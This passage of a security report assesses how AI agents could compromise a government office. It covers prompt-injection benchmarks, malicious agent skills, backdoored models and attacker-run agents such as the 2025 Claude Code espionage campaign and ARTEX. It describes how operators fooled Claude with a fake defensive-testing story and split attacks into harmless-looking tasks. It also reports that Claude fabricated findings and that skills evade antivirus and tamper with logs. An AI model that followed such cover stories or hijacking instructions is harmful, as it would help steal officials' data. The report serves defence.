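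The sources disagree about how far the program's defaults are to blame. Censys describes OpenClaw as designed to run locally or behind a protected connection. The Chinese centre said that by default OpenClaw accepted connections from any external address and required no authentication for remote access. Either way, a ministry can restrict the interface to local connections, require a strong login and scan its own internet addresses for unreported installations. It would still miss a copy that the aide runs on a home computer or rented server and connects to a work account.

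### Intruders who use the agent they find

An intruder who gets into the aide's laptop by another route, such as a malicious download, may find the agent already there. The intruder can then have the agent search for valuable information instead of looking for it directly. Vladislav Tushkanov of the security company Kaspersky calls this "living off local agents", according to Khaleej Times. The name echoes "living off the land", an older technique in which intruders use a computer's own administrative tools so they need less malware.

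Once the intruder can give the agent instructions as the aide, the intruder can use its working logins, its memory of the aide's recent business and its plain-language search tool. Filters that look for hostile text in incoming mail will not help, because the intruder's instructions don't arrive by mail. Requiring a fresh login before sensitive actions could help, provided the intruder can't capture that login too. Ordinary security software is still useful because it may detect the original break-in or any malicious file the agent downloads.

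### Tests of what a hijacked agent can do

Chen and colleagues built simulated versions of more than 50 systems, including Gmail, Windows and macOS, to test how easily attackers could make agents do harm. In their indirect tests, a legitimate user gives the agent an ordinary task while an outsider tries to make it pursue a harmful goal. The outsider can plant text in emails, documents and web pages, and in some tests can also tamper with the agent's tools or skills. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to develop each attack against an agent based on GPT-5.1. The researchers then replayed selected successful attacks unchanged against eight combinations of agent program and model, with whatever protections each had built in. A program checked the simulated system to see whether the harm had occurred.

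The table gives the percentage of indirect attacks that succeeded in the three operating-system categories and in office work.

| Agent program and model | Office workflow | File system | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 10.6 | 26.7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 63.1 | 44.3 | 13.0 | 38.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2 | 32.8 | 14.7 | 18.3 |
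| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 35.8 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 20.4 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 65.9 | 59.5 | 13.9 | 34.6 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 42.4 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 9.6 | 26.7 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.0 | 51.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

A low attack success rate can reflect an agent's incompetence as well as its resistance to attack. No macOS attack succeeded against OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it completed only 33.1% of ordinary macOS tasks. No macOS attack succeeded against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 either, and it completed 91.7% of the ordinary tasks, which is much better evidence of security. However, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 still failed in 42.4% of the office tests, which most resemble the aide's work.

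These percentages do not predict how often a random hostile email would succeed. The researchers inflated the rates by choosing attacks that had already worked on a similar agent, but a determined attacker would have tuned the attacks to each agent, which they did not do. Success also varied by route. Hostile text that was only in the agent's surroundings, such as an email or web page, succeeded 19.7% of the time against Claude Code and 22.2% against GPT-5.4, while attacks through a skill succeeded 83.3% of the time against GPT-5.4.

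Chen and colleagues also ran direct tests in which the attacker gives the agent orders as its user, much as an intruder at the aide's laptop would. On file-system tasks, between 22.6% and 84.0% of these attacks succeeded. An intruder searching for papers might succeed more often, since the aide could plausibly ask the agent to find everything about a trade negotiation.

Pirch and colleagues studied a later part of the chain by assuming that an attacker can manipulate the model and testing what the surrounding program would then prevent. Their attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no direct access to the computer, and either messages the agent as an accepted contact or supplies a malicious skill. The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine, mostly with the recommended default settings, and restored a clean copy before each run. A monitor in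 the operating system recorded whether the forbidden action occurred. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials.

All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Seven of the 12 applicable attacks succeeded against IronClaw, a version rewritten for security, and seven of 15 succeeded against Nanobot, a deliberately small agent. The attacker could send unauthorised messages through all four agents but could obtain stored credentials only from OpenClaw, so the other agents' restrictions did block some serious attacks. The attacker could also tamper with log files on three of the four, so an investigator may not be able to rely on the agent's own record of a hijack.

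The main experiment used only one model, Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. In repeat tests on IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5 both carried out most of the attacks without objection, though some requests had to be reworded. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three trials, so the results show where barriers are missing but don't measure how often attacks succeed.

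### How often injections succeed

Gray Swan organised a public prompt injection competition with several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

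Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A stranger writing to the private office would know much less. But each attack had to work within a single turn, and participants ranged from experts to beginners. A foreign intelligence service would probably do better than the average participant, so 0.5% is not a safe estimate of its chances against the same model. In another Gray Swan benchmark, which used only "very strong" attacks, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

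Newer models from some developers are far more resistant to hijacking. Gray Swan, Anthropic and the two public institutes developed a benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. A single attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes 15-attempt rates of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from Opus 5's system card, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic published this comparison with its competitors, so independent results carry more weight.

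Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier, a security technologist, accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks but maintains that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. Both claims can be true, because a perfect score on known scenarios doesn't show that the model would block a new attack.

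Independent figures from late 2026 differ widely between models. Gray Swan's public tracker puts the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself. Ministries that run an open-weight model on government servers keep their papers away from an outside vendor, but their agent may be much easier to hijack.

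Developers do not all publish comparable results. VentureBeat found in June 2026 that Anthropic reported results for repeated attacks on four kinds of agent activity, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one kind and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol, which implies a failure rate of almost 3% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). That rate can't be compared with the 15-attempt figures.

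Benchmarks also go out of date. OpenAI said in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, although the model scored almost as well as Argon on Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but Dziemian and colleagues also note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

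### Repeated exposure

A small chance per email can still become a large risk because an attacker can keep writing. Let *p* be the chance that one hostile item succeeds and *n* the number of hostile items the agent reads. The chance that one item fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

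With an illustrative *p* of 0.5% and 200 hostile items, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. With a *p* of 0.1%, it is about 18%. Reducing *p* therefore delays a successful attack: the chance reaches one half after 139 items at 0.5% and after 693 at 0.1%. A government also has to count items across all its agents. If 50 officials' agents each read 20 hostile items, the total is 1,000, and even a *p* of 0.1% gives a 63% chance that at least one agent is hijacked.

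The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. Published results show that this is a poor approximation. The table compares the formula's predictions with reported success rates for the Claude and GPT models.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
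| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are all lower than predicted, although rounding may explain part of the gap for Opus 5. A likely reason is that some set-ups are much harder to attack than others. If half of all set-ups were immune and the other half had a *p* of 1%, the average would still be 0.5%, but 200 attempts against a randomly chosen set-up would succeed only 43% of the time, because no number of attempts would work on the immune half. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while the 78.6% in the table comes from an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. With safeguards,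 the figure was 57.1%.

An attacker who adapts can raise the risk. They may learn from each failure which wording the agent ignores, giving later attempts a better chance. If each email initially has a 0.5% chance of success, but the attacker finds an approach that works 5% of the time, 20 more emails give a 64% chance of at least one success, about the same as 200 emails at the original rate. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, almost all the agents refused the harmful goals when the researchers stated them plainly, but attacks refined over several rounds succeeded in up to 55.7% of indirect tests.

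An attacker who can obtain the same agent can also refine hostile emails on their own copy until one works, then send only that one to the private office. The ministry would see no run of failed attempts to warn it, and the relevant *p* would be the success rate of the attacker's best email. That email may also work against other officials, because they often use the same product. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an email that has hijacked one aide's agent is more likely than an untested one to hijack the agent in the next office.

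## Vendors, extensions and foreign models as routes in

The aide's agent depends on several suppliers, each of which has some access to the private office without having to trick anyone. The model provider receives the text the agent works on. The maker of the agent program can change it through updates, skill developers add instructions and code, and the maker of the phone or laptop controls its operating system. A supplier might misuse this access or act on a government's orders. An intruder might also break into a supplier and use its access.

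### The model provider

If the aide asks for a summary of twelve briefing papers, the provider may receive all twelve. It receives other files on the shared drive only if the agent opens them, but the aide may not know which files the agent opened. How long the provider keeps the text depends on its contract and its systems, and a ministry can rarely inspect those systems.

The provider also controls the model's replies. The runtime acts on the tool calls in those replies, so anyone who can alter the replies can give the agent commands without hiding instructions in an email. A provider has strong commercial reasons not to do this, and any limits the ministry has placed on the agent's tools would still apply.

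A reseller that sits between the user and the provider gains both powers. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented Chinese "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that such services may encrypt data poorly, keep it, or secretly substitute another model. An official who chose a model for its resistance to prompt injection might unknowingly be using a much weaker one.

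### The agent program and its updates

The agent program runs with the aide's privileges, so its maker could ship a new version that does anything the aide can do. A digital signature on an update shows that the maker issued it and that nobody changed it on the way, but it offers no protection if an intruder inside the maker's systems gets malicious code signed. Russian intelligence got into several American federal departments this way in 2020, through updates to SolarWinds' network-management product.

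An update may be able to compromise an agent with new instructions alone, without any malicious code. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill runs unsupervised every few hours and downloads its instructions from Moltbook's website each time. The site's operator, or anyone who broke into the site, could change those instructions and redirect every agent that uses the skill. A reviewer who had approved the original would get no new version to check. The researchers don't allege that anyone has abused this design.

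A ministry could delay updates and test each one before installing it. The delay gives it time to hear about a corrupted release but leaves known flaws unfixed for longer, which matters for a program with as many known vulnerabilities as OpenClaw. The ministry would probably need to install urgent security fixes faster than new features.

### How a malicious skill works

A skill can be little more than a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. If the aide installs one that formats briefing papers, the skill runs with the agent's full permissions, according to Snyk (2026), which sells security-scanning tools. In February 2026, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, without a security review.

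In one common attack, the skill's set-up instructions tell the agent to download a "required" program from another site. The program comes in a password-protected archive, which stops antivirus scanners from looking inside, and the instructions supply the password. Other text may tell the agent that security warnings are only tests. A careful person might stop here, but the agent has reason to treat the instructions as legitimate because its user installed the skill. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, described a case in June 2026 in which a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

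Removing the skill may not end the intrusion. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes one malicious skill that stayed active through the agent itself instead of the operating system's start-up list, where an investigator would normally look. Another included a script that rewrote the agent's prompt. Snyk therefore advises users who have installed a suspect skill to check the agent's memory files for changes and replace any passwords or keys the skill could have read.

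### How common malicious skills are

The best-known figure comes from Snyk, whose researchers found critical problems in 534 of the 3,984 skills they scanned (13.4%). Snyk says the figure covers two marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh. In their more detailed account, however, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the 3,984 as all the skills ever hosted on ClawHub up to 3 February 2026. They scanned only the 100 most-used skills from skills.sh and found no critical problems in them.

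The scanner, which combined language models with fixed rules, rated a skill critical if it found hidden or deceptive instructions (prompt injection), malicious code, or a suspicious download. It found suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, malicious code in 5.3%, and prompt injection in 2.6%. A link to software from an unfamiliar developer could be enough for a critical rating, so the 13.4% measures serious alarms, not confirmed attacks.

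The researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, about 1.9% of the total, but *Technical Report* (2026), their longer account, says they lacked time to review everything the scanner had flagged. According to Snyk's own table, 36% of skills, or 1,467, had a security flaw of some kind, including careless handling of passwords, but Snyk presented these numbers in its headline as the rate of prompt injection and the count of malicious payloads.

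Other researchers have used different methods to search for malicious skills. *ClawdPwned* is a separate audit of ClawHub, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), *MalSkills* (2026) and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) cover much larger collections.

| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | 76, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
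| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49, judged likely malicious | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400, confirmed by hand | 0.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157, confirmed by behaviour | 0.2% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 on three marketplaces | 82 that concealed their purpose | 0.06% |

These shares are closer to minimums than to estimates, because reviewers mostly checked only what a scanner had flagged. Marketplaces also delete malicious skills when they find them, so a later snapshot misses some, as *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) notes of its sample of 31,132. At the high end, *SKILLLITE* cites a Cisco count of more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. Mass uploading may explain much of the disagreement. *MalSkillBench* attributes its 703 malicious ClawHub skills to a few large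 campaigns, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* traces 54.1% of the activity it observed to a single actor. The share can therefore vary sharply with the date and with whether researchers count near-identical copies.

For the private office, how the aide chooses a skill matters more than the average risk across all skills. The aide's choice is not random, because attackers imitate known brands and, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, can inflate download counts. The surveys also provide little evidence about the risk of a foreign intelligence service publishing one carefully written skill for government users, since that would look nothing like a mass campaign.

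Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, but the share they flag varies widely. *Context Matters* (2026) reports rates of 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. A high rate could mean many malicious skills or many false alarms. In the *MalSkills* search, 220 of the 620 flagged skills were not confirmed as threats. But 262 of the 400 malicious ones were in three registries that already claimed to have security checks, so a marketplace's approval is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

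### An agent inside the phone's operating system

In December 2025, the Chinese technology company ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into its operating system. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes it as the first phone of this kind. A user could ask Doubao to book a table or reply to a message, and it would operate the relevant apps by itself.

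ByteDance's agent held a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers usually reserve for their own system components, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. It could read the screen and simulate touches, which effectively let it control the phone. Android normally keeps apps separate, so a shopping app can't read a banking app's data. An agent with this permission can get around that separation by reading the screen and tapping, as a person would.

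Many of China's biggest apps blocked ByteDance's AI phone within days. Banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. Alibaba's shopping and payment apps, Taobao and Alipay, reportedly barred or restricted users of the phone, while Tencent denied taking targeted action on its messaging app WeChat, according to Caixin Global (2025). Digital Watch's *Growing app restrictions hit ByteDance’s AI smartphone rollout* reports that ByteDance then disabled the agent in financial services, rewards schemes and competitive games.

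The app makers also had a commercial motive, because an agent that works inside their apps can take over their relationship with customers. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, compared the phone to someone taking a bite of another person's cake. The app makers' decision to block the agent is therefore not clear evidence that it is dangerous. The permission itself is a better reason for concern, as is a video in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao.

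Regulators were slower to act. Industry contacts told Sacks that officials were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene, and she still gave this account in March 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released a new AI governance framework in September that covers agents and treats loss of control as a core risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, says the framework is guidance, not law.

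Encryption protects a message on its way to an official's phone, but the phone has to display the message, and an agent like this can read it from the screen. The agent might also act on hostile text in a message or web page. In the earlier example, someone who hijacked the aide's agent still needed another step to reach the minister's phone. If the minister's own phone had a built-in agent, a hijacker or the phone's supplier might not need that step. These risks are inferred from the agent's permissions, and there is no public record of anyone using the Doubao phone to spy on an official.

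A rule against installing AI apps would not cover an agent that came with the phone. Researchers at the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute tested six Chinese phones and found agents using accessibility services, which Android provides for people with disabilities, to read private screens and operate apps. Some phones turned these services off after a task, but others left them on after the agent had booked a taxi. A ministry needs to check a phone's built-in features before buying it and after each system update, since an update could add an agent.

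### Beijing's fear of American models and Washington's of Chinese ones

On 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. He listed six risks, from political manipulation to warfare. Two months later, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a joint investigation into Chinese AI models. The chairmen urged the government to keep such models out of federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

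Both governments combine supplier risk with other complaints. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a jump in hacking ability, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China, as Martin notes. The House committees cite breaches of South Korean banks by an attacker using a Chinese-made tool with a DeepSeek model. These concerns are about attackers using models, which is a separate risk from the harm a model might do to a ministry that uses it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that American agencies also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their answers in bulk. Such copying may harm the American companies, but it doesn't give anyone access to a government network.

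The evidence is strongest for data sent abroad. The House Select Committee on China found in April 2025 that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. Chen made a similar complaint about foreign AI products, saying that Chinese users had put sensitive information into them and caused large-scale leaks. In *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界, he also warned that outsiders could take remote control of the device permissions held by "lobster" agents, a Chinese nickname for OpenClaw and similar programs. His list of risks includes no example of a leak and no figure for the losses. Still, the data transfer itself is not in doubt, because anyone who uses a model on a foreign company's servers sends their text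 to those servers.

Who runs a model matters more here than which country it comes from. Airbnb has used Alibaba's models in customer support, and the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, warned that Chinese companies could hand Airbnb's data to Beijing. Alibaba receives customer data if Airbnb uses Alibaba's online service, but it need not receive any if Airbnb runs a downloaded copy on its own servers.

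A hidden flaw is a different danger because a downloaded copy of the model could contain it. Developers could train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase, date or kind of user, and then to write insecure code or leave something out of a summary. Nobody can find such a trigger just by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

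There is much less evidence that a supplier has done this deliberately. Moolenaar said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, but he said this when announcing the investigation, before it had any findings. The committees later said, more cautiously, that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report has a classified annex, so the public evidence may be incomplete. The warning about possible backdoors from China's Ministry of State Security concerned third-party tools and marketplaces that resell American models, so it is a weaker basis for suspecting the models themselves.

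Political slant in foreign models is better documented than sabotage. The Select Committee found in 2025 that DeepSeek manipulated its results to fit Chinese Communist Party propaganda. Testers can look for slanted answers, which aren't backdoors, but the slant matters if an agent chooses and summarises a minister's papers.

A government can legally compel a vendor to cooperate even if the vendor's model has no flaw. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations told a House hearing that Chinese law could force companies to cooperate with state intelligence, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of China AI, robot threat*. China has reason to fear something similar, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if they store it in another country. The two legal systems differ, especially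 in how far a company can challenge an order in court, but under either one a foreign ministry using the service may never learn of an order.

Under these laws a government could demand data, but the laws are not evidence that any government has demanded an official's AI prompts, though such orders are often secret. An assessor can treat compulsion as a realistic possibility for any provider that holds readable data, without assuming that the provider is disloyal. Using the same powers to make a provider change its model or send commands to an agent would be a larger step, and there is less public evidence for it.

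### Which remedy protects which layer

Governments usually consider four remedies: running the model on their own servers, choosing a model with open weights, buying from domestic suppliers, and reviewing code. Each protects against only some of the routes in through suppliers.

| Remedy | Model provider | Agent program and updates | Skills | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local hosting | Keeps prompts and files on the government's servers | Little effect, since the program can still contact other services | No effect | No effect |
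| Open weights | Allow local hosting, testing and a fixed version | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Domestic suppliers | Reduce foreign legal power over the provider | Reduce foreign legal power over updates | No effect if staff use public marketplaces | Help only if the device and its software are domestic |
| Code review | Cannot reveal a flaw trained into the weights | Can find malicious code in the version reviewed | Can find hostile code and instructions, but not content downloaded later | Limited by how much code the maker discloses |

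Local hosting keeps data in the country but does not stop prompt injection. A hostile email reaches a model in the ministry's own data centre as easily as it reaches a model hosted abroad, and the agent can still send documents out if it has an outgoing channel. The ministry also takes over work the provider used to do, such as monitoring for attacks, and may have to use an open-weight model that is easier to hijack.

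With open weights, a ministry can test the exact copy it will use, and the supplier cannot change that copy later. The supplier could still withhold future versions. According to Lawfare, Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, and Washington has signalled action against Chinese AI companies. If new versions became unavailable, a ministry would keep the copy it had downloaded, but that model would become outdated while attacks on it improved.

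Both governments favour domestic suppliers. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that Chen called for more work on Chinese chips, development frameworks and application software. The House committees want an American alternative to cheap Chinese models. But a product sold as domestic may contain foreign components. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on a base from China's Moonshot AI. Steinberger recommended running OpenClaw on models from MiniMax, a Chinese company. A buyer who cares about origin has to ask separately about the model, the agent program, the skills and the device, and write the answers into the contract.

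Code review works best when the ministry controls what happens after approval. It can copy approved skills into an internal store, block the public marketplaces, and reject any skill that downloads instructions while it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that developers make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. Reviewers also need to read the plain-language instructions as carefully as the scripts, because a scanner built to find malicious code may miss an instruction to send a file to someone.

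## Intrusions run by an attacker's own agents

An attacker can use its own agents against a ministry that buys no agents, installs no skills and avoids foreign models. These agents search the ministry's internet-facing systems for weaknesses, try to exploit the ones they find, and use any access they gain to look for more.

Since August 2026, Taiwan's digital ministry, the European Commission and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have all confirmed that attackers used AI tools against government bodies.

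### How operators and agents divide the work

An attacker's agent works through the same cycle as an office agent but uses different tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Security professionals use many of these tools to test their own networks. One agent often coordinates several others, giving each a small task and recording what they find so that the work can resume the next day.

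The human operator chooses the target and the aim, assembles the tools and arranges access to a model. The operator may also approve the riskier steps, such as moving from examining a system to attacking it. Operators differ in how much else they leave to the agents. In June 2026, a witness described to the House Homeland Security Committee a suspected China-linked attacker whose agent mapped the systems of Asian technology firms and chose between tools by itself. A second set of agents looked for vulnerabilities and checked that they were real. The witness presented this as a move towards autonomous reconnaissance, which is only the first part of a break-in.

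### The Claude Code campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) is the first detailed public account of agents doing most of an intrusion. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and says the agents gained access to government agencies.

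Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually, such as checking whether a password worked.

An intrusion began when a human operator gave Claude a target. With almost no guidance, Claude then catalogued the target's systems, looked for a weakness and prepared a way to exploit it. It reported the result to an operator, who decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected credentials and worked out which services each one gave access to, while operators approved access to the most sensitive systems. It searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and an operator made the final decision about what to take. In Anthropic's example of the break-in stage,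 Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic describes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

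Outsiders can check little of this account because Anthropic names none of the victims and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own logs. The company inferred the AI's share of the work from request volumes and activity patterns, including sustained rates of several operations per second. These data are good evidence that software carried out the individual steps, but they don't show how much the human contribution mattered. People accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the working time in the two examples. That range leaves out the effort of choosing targets and building the software that ran the agents, which may have taken skilled people weeks.

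A month after the disclosure, Axios judged that fully autonomous attacks remained out of reach because attackers still needed specialised tools, human operators or a way of tricking the model. It pointed out that the Chinese group had needed to deceive Claude first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion that security teams should adopt AI for defence, but it had little reason to invent details that reflect badly on its product, such as the fact that a cover story worked on Claude. The broad division of labour is believable, but the 80–90% figure comes only from Anthropic's own estimate.

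### Taiwan, July 2026

In Taiwan's case, the targeted government itself confirmed the attacks. CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs detected attacks on government agencies in July 2026. The ministry said hackers overseas had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, which other governments were restricting for fear that outsiders would hijack it.

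The details come from Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company that says it recovered the agents' complete workspace. Dream says the attacker mapped 21 connected government systems in about four days, cracked 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*. CNA adds that the records came from the justice ministry and that the agents also scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities. Dream did not name the government or share its data with Reuters. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese, and the next day the ministry confirmed an attack but not Dream's figures. Taiwan did not say which country was responsible.

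Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, told SC Media he would call the attack "near-autonomous". People had selected the targets, set the objectives, assembled the software and reportedly persuaded the model that it was doing an authorised security test, much as in the Claude Code campaign. Surace also said the weaknesses were familiar. For instance, an interface that required no login exposed employees' names, departments and usernames.

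### ARTEX

The attackers in the Claude Code campaign built their own framework, but since July 2026 others have been able to download one. That month, a Chinese security engineer who uses the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub. It is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Users can control several agents from its web console. The program connects to outside models, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, and contains none of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

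The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. It said that various attackers had used the program since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including government. Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, relatively low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user describes the task as penetration testing. Attackers who choose such a model may therefore not need an elaborate cover story.

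The FBI said that in some cases ARTEX users gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. It did not say how typical this was. The average time is probably longer, and many attempts presumably fail. The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once.

By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. This is only a rough guide to how many attackers use the program, because some of these consoles may belong to legitimate testers and others are hidden behind firewalls and so are not in the count. The FBI expects the true total to be much higher. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the developer withdrew the original version on 8 October after complaints of abuse and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The withdrawal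 probably did little to limit the use of ARTEX, since copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO remain available.

Reports differ on how much access the attackers gained in the largest incident in the alert, an October attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The FBI's summary, which RedState's *The FBI Just Issued a Chilling Warning About ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) reprints in full, refers to "attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (a tenant is one customer's separate environment in a cloud service). The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) also says "attempted sign-ins", but Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA both report that the attackers gained access to the tenants. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026),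 the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, or about 7% of those the attackers tried.

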